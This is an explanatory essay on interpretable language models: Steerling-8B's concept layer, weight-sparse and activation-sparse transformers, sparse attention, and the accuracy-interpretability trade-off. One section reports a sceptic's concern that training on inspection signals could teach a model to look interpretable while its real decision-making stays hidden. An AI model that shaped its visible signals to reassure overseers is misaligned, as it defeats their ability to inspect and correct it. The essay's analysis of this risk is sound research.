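The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, such as "Fire behavior and resistance", and about 130 cover tone, references to demographic groups and subjects relevant to alignment. The labels are noisy. When a language model rated how well they fitted passages that the smaller model hadn't seen, the average was 2.94, on a scale where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present".

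Guide Labs also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine annotators saw only these words and tried to name the concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27%, and mostly noise in 17%.

For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators then rated how well various names fitted the words, from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from:

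| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the names make sense for the text they label. But the word lists come from the training text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study doesn't show that a concept inside the model matches its name. To test that, Guide Labs looked at the words that each concept makes most likely in the model's output. A language model rated how well those words matched the concept's name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

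### Splitting every output score into three parts

Steerling-8B writes by filling in masked *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, its main network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, the *hidden state* h. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a set of weights W for each possible token to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits h:

h = known + unknown + residual

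- The **known** part is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each Atlas label. The weight is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the concept is present.
- The **unknown** part is built the same way from 101,196 further vectors that have no labels and acquire their meaning during training.
- The **residual** is whatever is left of h after subtracting the other two.

The final step is linear, so each token's score splits up too:

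score = known · W + unknown · W + residual · W

The known part then splits into one number per concept, which ranks the concepts. When the model answers a question about whether to put all one's savings into a single stock, "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" are among the top concepts. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position, which keeps the rankings manageable.

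The decomposition is exact because the residual is defined as the remainder. The three parts would still add up to h if all the concept vectors were replaced with random numbers, so whether the parts mean anything depends on training.

### The losses that give the parts their meaning

The training objective is:

objective = language loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss + λ₃ × independence loss

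All three penalty strengths are 1. The language loss measures how well the model fills in the masked tokens.

Concept labels apply to a whole passage, not to single tokens, so the concept loss compares each label with the predicted probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage. For example, if the model gives a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at the three tokens of a passage, the predicted probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78.

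The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what remains of h after subtracting the correct known concepts, which leaves less for the residual. The independence loss discourages the unknown part from repeating what the known part contains. This is meant to prevent double counting like that in the knee x-ray example. Training also randomly drops the residual so the model can't depend on it too much.

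To limit leakage, Guide Labs borrows from independent training. Early on, the output layer receives the correct known concepts instead of the model's estimates. During the main training run, the share of correct concepts falls to one half. In a smaller test model, when the share fell to zero, the match between concepts and their names scored about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7.

But a model in use has no correct labels, so a final stage of training on 150 billion tokens reduces their share to zero. From then on, the language loss can push the estimates to carry extra information, just as in joint training. Guide Labs names leakage as a danger, but none of its four interpretability measures compares the information in the concept values with that in the labels. The independence measure worsened late in the main run, as the model relied more on its own estimates, and the final stage partly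 reversed the decline.

### How much of a prediction has a name

Guide Labs measures how much the concepts contribute with this formula, where the bars mean that signs are ignored:

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Steerling-8B averages 87.6%. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a similar figure of over 84%. Both figures include the unknown concepts, and neither source publishes a figure for the known concepts alone. Three invented predictions show how much this leaves open:

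| Known | Unknown | Residual | Token's score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 87.5% |
| 3.5 | −3.5 | 1 | 1 | 87.5% |

Named concepts supply most of the score in the first and an eighth of it in the second. In the third, the known and unknown parts cancel out, and the net score equals the residual. Any mixture of the three could produce the published average.

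Some unknown concepts may turn out to be readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* scores concepts on how coherent and distinct they are. Most unknown concepts score around 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known concepts, but the two distributions overlap substantially. Still, somebody has to work out what each unknown concept means after training, the kind of work the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

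The residual seems to matter less in the finished model, where Guide Labs found that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe an earlier design with no residual in the output. Guide Labs added one because a smaller test model trained without it was clearly worse, scoring about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. Because the residual is a side channel, it makes the explanation less complete, which the company accepted in return for better performance.

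### Whether the concept layer slows the model's improvement

Guide Labs trained two kinds of language model, ordinary next-token models and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, each with and without the concept module. It varied the models' size and the amount of computation, found the best size for each compute budget, and fitted curves to the results. The company concludes that the module changes the scaling exponents by a "small, fixed" amount for each kind of model, and that the penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

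The fitted curves imply these reductions in loss from ten times as much computation:

| | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token models | 13% | 15% |
| Diffusion models | 11% | 15% |

Guide Labs doesn't claim that the models with concepts would eventually overtake the others, although extrapolating the curves would predict it. It attributes the steeper curves to the smallest models, whose performance the module hurts most. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that we can't use the curves to estimate precisely how much the module would hurt a large model's performance. The models without concepts were trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, and Steerling-8B used about 760 times as much. The runs are evidence that the penalty doesn't grow quickly, but they don't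 establish that it stays fixed.

All four interpretability measures, including the concept contribution and the match between concepts and names, improved with more computation. The curves from small models predicted a concept contribution of 91.9% for Steerling-8B, somewhat above the actual 87.6%.

Guide Labs also compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which it says used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

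| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The six models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower, close to the 10% that Guide Labs states. But the two oldest models lower that average, and Steerling-8B trails OLMo 2 by nearly 16 points. The models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer. That would require an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the layer, which the comparison doesn't include.

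### Could the labels be decoration?

In a post about the *Steerling-8B* release on the forum reader GreaterWrong, a sceptic objects that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The sceptic calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. Such training can teach the model to produce a reassuring signal instead of changing what it does.

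Taken literally, this objection fails because a known concept adds its value times a fixed weight to each token's score, so an active concept with a non-zero weight does affect the output. A probe does not guarantee any such effect. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues on these grounds for building control into the model, and the arithmetic is correct. However, the effect may be tiny, and the main network, which determines which concepts are active, is as opaque as any other. Guide Labs also reports that the model detects known concepts in text with an AUC of 96.2%, but a model can detect a concept without relying on it.

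Interventions are a better test. Guide Labs chose 72 concepts at random and tried to make the model write about them by adding each concept's vector to its hidden states. A language model then scored the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is:

| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
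| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the final stage of training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the final stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The vectors clearly have effects related to their names, which suggests that the labels are meaningful. But asking for the concept in the prompt worked about as well overall. Before the final training stage, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. The final stage included training on steering, which rewarded the model for activating the added concept and using words typical of it. The later scores therefore partly measure how well the model learned this exercise. They also measure the effect of forcing a concept on the model, whereas the objection is about what drives its ordinary predictions.

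For ordinary predictions, the unlabelled share is the larger problem. A model could pass nearly all of its score through the concept module while the named concepts supply only a small fraction of it. Leakage affects even that fraction. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. A reader would misunderstand the concept's effect on the output even though it was measured exactly.

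So the objection fails as the post states it, but a weaker version still stands, which is that the concepts affect the output but their names describe only part of what they do. Guide Labs could test this by removing the known and unknown parts one at a time and reporting how much worse the model gets. It could also retrain a small version with shuffled concept labels. If the known part contributed as much to the predictions with shuffled labels as with real ones, that contribution would not depend on the names.

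## Train language models with few connections or few active neurons

Guide Labs had to label Steerling-8B's concepts before training, and the model's main network is still opaque. Other researchers limit how many connections a language model can have, or how many of its neurons can be active at once. They don't choose concepts in advance, but examine the trained network to find out what the remaining parts do.

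### More features than neurons

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are the main obstacle to interpreting a network one neuron at a time. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron in an image model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They found such neurons especially common in language models.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several features. In this field, a feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French".

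For example, four neurons form six pairs, so they can represent six topics if each topic activates its own pair. But each neuron belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three unrelated topics, and a person who looks at one neuron sees no common theme. The active neurons also don't identify the topics when a text covers two of them. A text about the topics assigned to neurons 1 and 2 and to neurons 3 and 4 activates all four neurons, and so does a text about the topics assigned to 1 and 3 and to 2 and 4.

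Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together, as is true of most properties of text. Training favors it because sharing neurons lets a network represent more features and predict better, but sharing also makes the network harder to interpret. If the superposition hypothesis is right, training that prevents sharing will either make the model worse or require a much larger one.

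### Sparse weights, sparse activations and experts

Nearly all language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a hidden state for each token and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, *attention* copies information between tokens, and a *feed-forward block* of neurons then processes each token separately.

Suppose a feed-forward block has 1,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons, and compare several ways to make it sparse:

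| Design | Incoming connections | Connections into the neurons active for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sparse weights, 1 in 1,000 kept | 4,000 | at most 4,000 |
| Sparse activations, 8 neurons active | 4,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Mixture of experts, 2 of 8 active | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A model with sparse weights has the same few connections for every input, so a person can trace them without knowing the input. If the activations are sparse instead, only eight neurons are active for a given token, but each still has 1,000 incoming weights, and the next token may activate a different eight.

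The sub-networks in a mixture of experts are usually dense, but Yutong Gao and colleagues describe versions designed to be easier to interpret. MoE-X makes activity within each expert sparse, and Monet splits the block into hundreds of thousands of tiny experts so that each can correspond to a single feature.

### An early attempt with a new activation function

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to discourage superposition by changing the activation function. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by its share in a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

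SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

If one of four neurons has the value 4 and the others have 0, the 4 falls only to about 3.8. If all four have the value 1, each falls to 0.25. A feature spread over several neurons therefore shrinks much more than one concentrated in a single neuron.

In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. An extra normalisation step restored the performance, but it also scales small values back up. Elhage and colleagues warn that this scaling may let through features spread over several neurons, so SoLU may make some features readable by "hiding" others.

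### Keeping one connection in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limit the connections instead. (Leo Gao of OpenAI, the first author, is not the Yutong Gao of the survey.) They trained transformers on Python code with this procedure:

1. **Update** all the weights in the ordinary way.
2. **Cut.** In every weight matrix, keep the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
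3. **Tighten.** Repeat both steps with a slightly smaller share of weights. The share usually falls steadily from 100% to its target over the first half of training and then stays there.

In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. A removed connection can return, because the next update still changes weights that were set to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights and keeps only the two largest in absolute value. After an update the weights are 0.90, −0.11, 0.10 and 0.02, so the last two are set to zero. If the next update gives 0.90, −0.05, 0.06 and 0.01, the third connection replaces the second.

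This is a hard constraint on L0, as in best-subset selection, but nobody can compare all the subsets of millions of weights. Keeping the largest weights is a shortcut with no guarantee that they are the best ones to keep. Leo Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to an L0 penalty on a small language task, and its loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity. (A language model's *loss* is its average error in predicting the next token.)

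The models contain one dense table, which records which token tends to follow which, and they add the relevant row to their output scores. Leo Gao and colleagues accept this table because its meaning is simple and because it means the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs. They also limit activity mildly, allowing one value in four to be active. Stricter limits eventually worsened the trade-off between performance and readability.

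### Finding the part that does a task

To measure readability, Leo Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one task, it chooses a single or a double quotation mark to end a string. In another, it chooses one or two closing brackets to end a list, and in a third, the correct choice depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

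For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that can do it. They gave every *node*, such as a neuron or an entry that a layer reads from the hidden state, a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. A second training run left the model's weights alone and adjusted only the switches, minimising:

objective = task loss + a charge for each node left on

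They then set the circuit's size so that its loss was 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Their main measure of interpretability is the number of *edges* in the circuit (the non-zero weights between its nodes), averaged over the tasks.

At equal loss on the training text, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. The circuits were necessary for the tasks, since performance fell severely when the researchers removed only the circuit.

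Part of this reduction comes from measuring circuits by their number of edges. If ten nodes feed ten others in a dense network, nearly all 100 possible edges exist, but in a sparse network there may be only a dozen. The sparse circuit is still easier to trace, but having 16 times fewer edges doesn't necessarily mean it involves 16 times fewer ideas. The sparse model also needs far more computation to reach the same loss as the dense one.

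### How the network closes a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which is small enough to describe completely. Suppose the input is `print("hello`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`.

Two neurons in the first feed-forward block detect the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either type of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

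A later attention head copies the type of the opening quotation mark to the end of the string. In attention, each token has a *key*, a *value* and a *query*. The head multiplies the current token's query by each earlier token's key to determine how much weight that token gets, then copies the weighted average of the tokens' values. In this circuit, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The query is a positive constant, so the opening quotation mark gets most of the weight.

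Suppose, for illustration, that the query is 5 and the key is 1 at the quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The quotation mark then gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94, which favours `")` or `')` respectively.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network. This circuit uses nine of them, and the other 32 do something else. Some of the nodes change meaning across the training text, so the explanation is reliable for this task but only partly reliable elsewhere.

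### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

The bracket task provides stronger evidence of understanding. Its circuit detects opening brackets and averages the detections over all tokens so far. A second attention head then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count open brackets, because two among 20 tokens give 0.1, and so does one among ten. Leo Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat a long enough nested list as a flat one, and the complete model did close such lists with too few brackets. They also predicted that stray opening brackets in a code comment would cause the opposite error, and this happened too. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

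This is the best result in the paper, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably not have predicted these failures. But Leo Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. This circuit would be hard to find without already knowing which task to look for. Small circuits can also mislead. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes on to examine single weights.

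### Sparser or wider

When a model's total size is fixed, making its weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. The share of weights kept therefore works like the penalty strength λ in a simpler model.

Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss. For example, a matrix with 1,000 inputs, 4,000 neurons and 40,000 non-zero weights has ten of these weights per neuron. Doubling the inputs and the neurons leaves five per neuron, so each neuron is easier to trace. It also gives the 40,000 weights 16 million possible positions instead of 4 million, so training can find a better arrangement.

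Leo Gao and colleagues also tested readability by replacing each node in a circuit with a simple on-off switch, because a node is easier to explain if its exact strength doesn't matter. This generally harmed circuits less in models with *more* non-zero weights, although the results were noisy. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Anyone who tunes such a model for circuit size alone should therefore check the effect on other properties that readers need.

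### A hundred to a thousand times the computation

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Most of their weights are zero, but today's chips can't skip the zeros efficiently. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers can do about 16 times as many operations per second as all the other units combined, but scattered nonzero weights don't fit into dense blocks. Training also has to calculate updates for the zero weights, because otherwise removed connections could never return.

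Better software would recover some of the lost efficiency, but Leo Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built hardware couldn't make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the best dense models, but they hope for a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

So far they have not got close. They found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, still lists this as an open problem.

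One of the OpenAI researchers writes in a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that having to train a special model is a "downside" they accept to get clean circuits. The models are therefore best treated as objects of research. This method can't currently produce a readable language model for real users.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

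Leo Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside *bridges*, which translate the dense model's internal activity into the sparse model's and back, before every attention and feed-forward block. The objective has several parts:

- The sparse model should predict code well by itself.
- Each bridge should translate accurately in both directions.
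- A hybrid that starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other should give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

They then took a channel that encodes the type of quotation mark in a four-layer sparse model, changed it from "double" to "single", and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that encodes whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model shifted in the expected direction, but less strongly.

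These are two hand-picked examples in tiny models, and Leo Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The bridged sparse model is also a surrogate and, as with other surrogates, may not match the model that makes the predictions. The bridges allow a better test of this than comparing answers, since a change to the sparse model should have a matching effect inside the dense model. For large models, Leo Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals.

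### Eight active neurons at a time

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, leave the weights dense and limit the number of active neurons. Their rule, called TopK, applies in every feed-forward block:

output = V_out × TopK(ReLU(V_in × input))

V_in and V_out are the block's incoming and outgoing weights. TopK keeps the K largest ReLU outputs and sets the rest to zero. If K is 2 and five neurons have the values 0.2, 1.5, 0, 0.9 and 0.4, only 1.5 and 0.9 remain. The output is 1.5 times the second neuron's outgoing weights plus 0.9 times the fourth's, so a reader has to explain two contributions instead of four.

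Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models on short children's stories. The hidden state has 256 numbers, and the number of neurons in each block is 256 × M. They combined seven widths, from M = 1 to M = 64, with K = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. This formula fits the resulting losses:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Both exponents are small and negative, so the loss falls slowly as the model gets wider or more neurons can be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or 1.032, an increase of about 3%. To cancel this, M^0.038 has to rise by the same factor, so M has to rise by:

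8^(0.015/0.038) = 8^0.395 ≈ 2.3

A block with eight active neurons therefore needs about 2.3 times as many neurons in total as one with 64 active neurons. This ratio ranges from 1.9 to 3.0 when calculated with the ends of the published confidence intervals for the exponents.

Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that large, readable models may not have to predict worse. But the formula is only approximate. For M = 32 and K = 8, it predicts a loss of 1.44, and the actual loss was 1.466. That gap is more than half as large as the effect of cutting K from 64 to 8. They also trained each model only once.

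The factor of 2.3 also compares two sparse models. The dense model that matched the loss of the main sparse model (M = 32, K = 8) had M = 4, so the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons. Widening also has a limit, because some neurons stop responding to any input. At K = 8, this happened to 3.5% of neurons when M = 32 and 22.9% when M = 64.

### Whether the neurons have one meaning each

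Korznikov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to measure how readable the neurons were. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the passages that activated the neuron most. It then used only the description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Half of the new passages did, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per block | Limit on active neurons | Description score |
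|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The equal-width comparison is the most useful because it shows that extra neurons alone don't explain the gain. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons themselves and found a clear meaning for every one, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

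A good description predicts when a neuron is active but doesn't show how the neuron affects the output. To find that out, the researchers looked for circuits, which are groups of neurons that together produce a prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability, and removing them reduced it to about a fifth. One of them responds to hunger, and strongly reversing it made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach 95%.

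Each of these circuits explains the prediction of one word after one prompt, while Leo Gao and colleagues' circuits have to work for a whole task, so the sizes of the two kinds of circuit aren't comparable. The single-prompt circuits also contain only feed-forward neurons, although attention still moves information between tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the five-layer model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. Concepts like "hungry" and "loud noise" are easy to name, so we can't tell from the scores whether eight active neurons per block would be as readable in a model that writes legal arguments.

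### What one dense neuron contains

The sparse model also lets researchers observe superposition under controlled conditions. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse model's blocks, which has 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity was concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, but a typical dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed four unrelated patterns, including words for parts of the body and expressions of time.

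The superposition hypothesis predicts this result when a network has to fit many features into few neurons. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, which learn from text rather than by imitating a sparse block.

The same block is also a test for post-hoc methods, because the right answer is known. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to break a network's activity down into readable features by learning to reconstruct it from a few parts at a time. The features it found had an average similarity of 0.465 to the block's real outgoing weights, where 1 is a perfect match. A *transcoder*, which learns to reproduce the block's whole calculation from input to output, reached 0.709. So a popular method can largely miss a clean set of features even where one exists.

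### Removing attention links from a finished model

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) train an existing model further so that its attention uses fewer links between tokens. This avoids training a model from scratch.

Each possible link gets a gate, which is either open or shut. The chance that it opens depends on the same queries and keys that attention already uses, so the original weights still fit. Training then solves this problem:

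minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

This method minimises complexity while capping the loss at τ, which is set slightly above the original model's loss. The earlier methods did the reverse. Capping the loss suits someone who knows how much accuracy they can give up but not how simple the model can become. As in other constrained methods, the algorithm adjusts the weight on the loss automatically during training.

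| Model | Parameters | Original loss | Target loss | Attention links still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The abstract describes this as no loss of performance, which is nearly right. An increase of 0.04 in cross-entropy lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 4%. OLMo also largely kept its scores on a range of standard tests.

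For GPT-2, 0.22% is fewer than ten links per attention head in a 64-token text. On the task of continuing a repeated string of letters, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks in both models, the sparse versions' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals'. The number of heads is the fairer measure, because the training removes links directly.

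The method makes it easier to see where information moves, but not what it is. The feed-forward blocks have no sparsity constraint, so superposition in their neurons can remain. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues traced the main path from "large" to "small" through five heads instead of more than forty, but they needed transcoders to identify the features at each end. Still, this is the most practical method here for someone who already has a large model, and it has worked at a much larger scale than weight-sparse training has.

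### Large models that are sparse for other reasons

Some larger models have sparse activity even though nobody trained them to be readable. *BitSparse* (2026) found that about 93% of the activations in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model, were zero. In a 162-million-parameter model, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during ordinary training. *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (2026) builds sparsity into the design of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, using blocks that send each token along a few branches of a tree.

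*BitSparse* aims to save memory, and its figures don't measure whether the active neurons are easier to understand. Nemotron-H leaves about 7% of its neurons active, compared with 0.1% in Korznikov and colleagues' main model.

Ordinary neurons may be more useful than their reputation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the feed-forward neurons of existing language models describe the models' activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. They used those neurons to trace circuits without retraining anything, so it is worth trying to trace a circuit in the existing model before training a sparse one.

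## Estimate what the constraint costs in accuracy

Anyone who asks for a short rule list or a monotone curve will want to know how much accuracy they would lose. Many researchers assume that such constraints always reduce accuracy. The US defence research agency DARPA has shown a chart suggesting that more explainable models perform worse. Caruana and colleagues wrote in their pneumonia paper that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility", although their own readable model beat a random forest.

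Cynthia Rudin disagrees, writing in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy "contentious".

The two sides often mean different things by accuracy. A constraint can never improve a model's best possible fit to the training data, but it can improve predictions on new data.

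### Why a constraint can raise or lower the error

Suppose a courier company wants to predict delivery times from two depots. Deliveries take 50 minutes on average from one depot and 52 from the other, and individual deliveries vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. A flexible model estimates a separate average for each depot, and a constrained model has to use one average for both. These are the expected squared errors:

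| Training deliveries per depot | Training error, flexible | Training error, constrained | New-data error, flexible | New-data error, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 13 | 24 | 21 |
| 8 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 16.9 | 16.2 | 17.1 |

The constrained model never fits the training data better, because the flexible model can also use the same number for both depots. With two deliveries per depot, the constrained model still predicts new deliveries better, because it estimates its one number from four deliveries instead of two. With 100 per depot, the flexible model estimates the two-minute difference accurately enough to predict better than the constrained model, which ignores that difference.

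Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, describe this with a standard formula:

error on new data = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data. In the example, the approximation error is 16 for the flexible model and 17 for the constrained one. With two deliveries per depot, the estimation errors are 8 and 4.

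Restricting the model class can't reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error by more than the approximation error increases. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible. With more data, the estimation errors of the restricted and unrestricted classes both shrink towards zero, leaving only the difference in approximation error. A constraint may therefore reduce accuracy with data from 500,000 patients even if it doesn't with data from 500.

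Their analysis assumes that someone has decided which models count as interpretable without looking at the training data. It doesn't cover the case where an expert looks at fitted models and rejects the odd ones, which they leave as an open problem.

There can also be a simple, accurate model that no algorithm can find in a reasonable time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Finding such a rule is computationally hard, but an equivalent and much longer formula is easy to learn. With 20 yes-or-no features, the longer formula is built from a pool of 64,000 combinations of three conditions. Some of the accuracy loss that people attribute to interpretability therefore comes from a poor search, like the one or two percentage points that greedy trees lose to optimal ones.

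### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for the success of simple models relies on the *Rashomon set*. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman used it for the way many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as:

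Rashomon set = all models f in the class with error(f) ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

The error is usually the training error, and the analyst chooses the margin θ. If the lowest error is 10% and θ is 0.01, every model with an error of up to 11% belongs to the Rashomon set. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of models in the class that belong to this set.

The argument goes as follows:

1. A class of complex models contains simpler ones, just as the trees of depth seven include all those of depth three.
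2. On many datasets, a large number of the complex models are nearly as good as the best.
3. If the simple models lie scattered throughout the class, some of them are probably among the good ones.
4. An analyst who searches only the simple models will then find one that is nearly as accurate as the best complex model.

Semenova and colleagues consider an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 has at least a 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs 5,156 models.

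Ratios on real data are far smaller. Semenova and colleagues estimated them on 38 public datasets by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven for each fold, and the ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷%. By the same calculation, a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ simple models, so luck can't explain why simple models do well.

A second proof doesn't need random sampling. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple one close to it, and that a small change to a model changes its error only slightly. If moving to the nearest simple model never adds more than half a percentage point of error, then the simple model nearest to the best complex one is at most half a point worse. This would be true even if there were only one good complex model, so the guarantee comes mainly from the assumption that good complex models have simple ones close to them. A large Rashomon set adds more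 simple models to choose from.

The experiments are more useful in practice. Wherever the ratio was large, five standard algorithms, ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees, came within about five percentage points of each other, though five points could still matter a great deal to a hospital. The algorithms sometimes performed similarly when the ratio was small too, so similar performance doesn't prove that the ratio is large. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms first. If these perform about equally well, the slower search for a simple model is probably worth starting.

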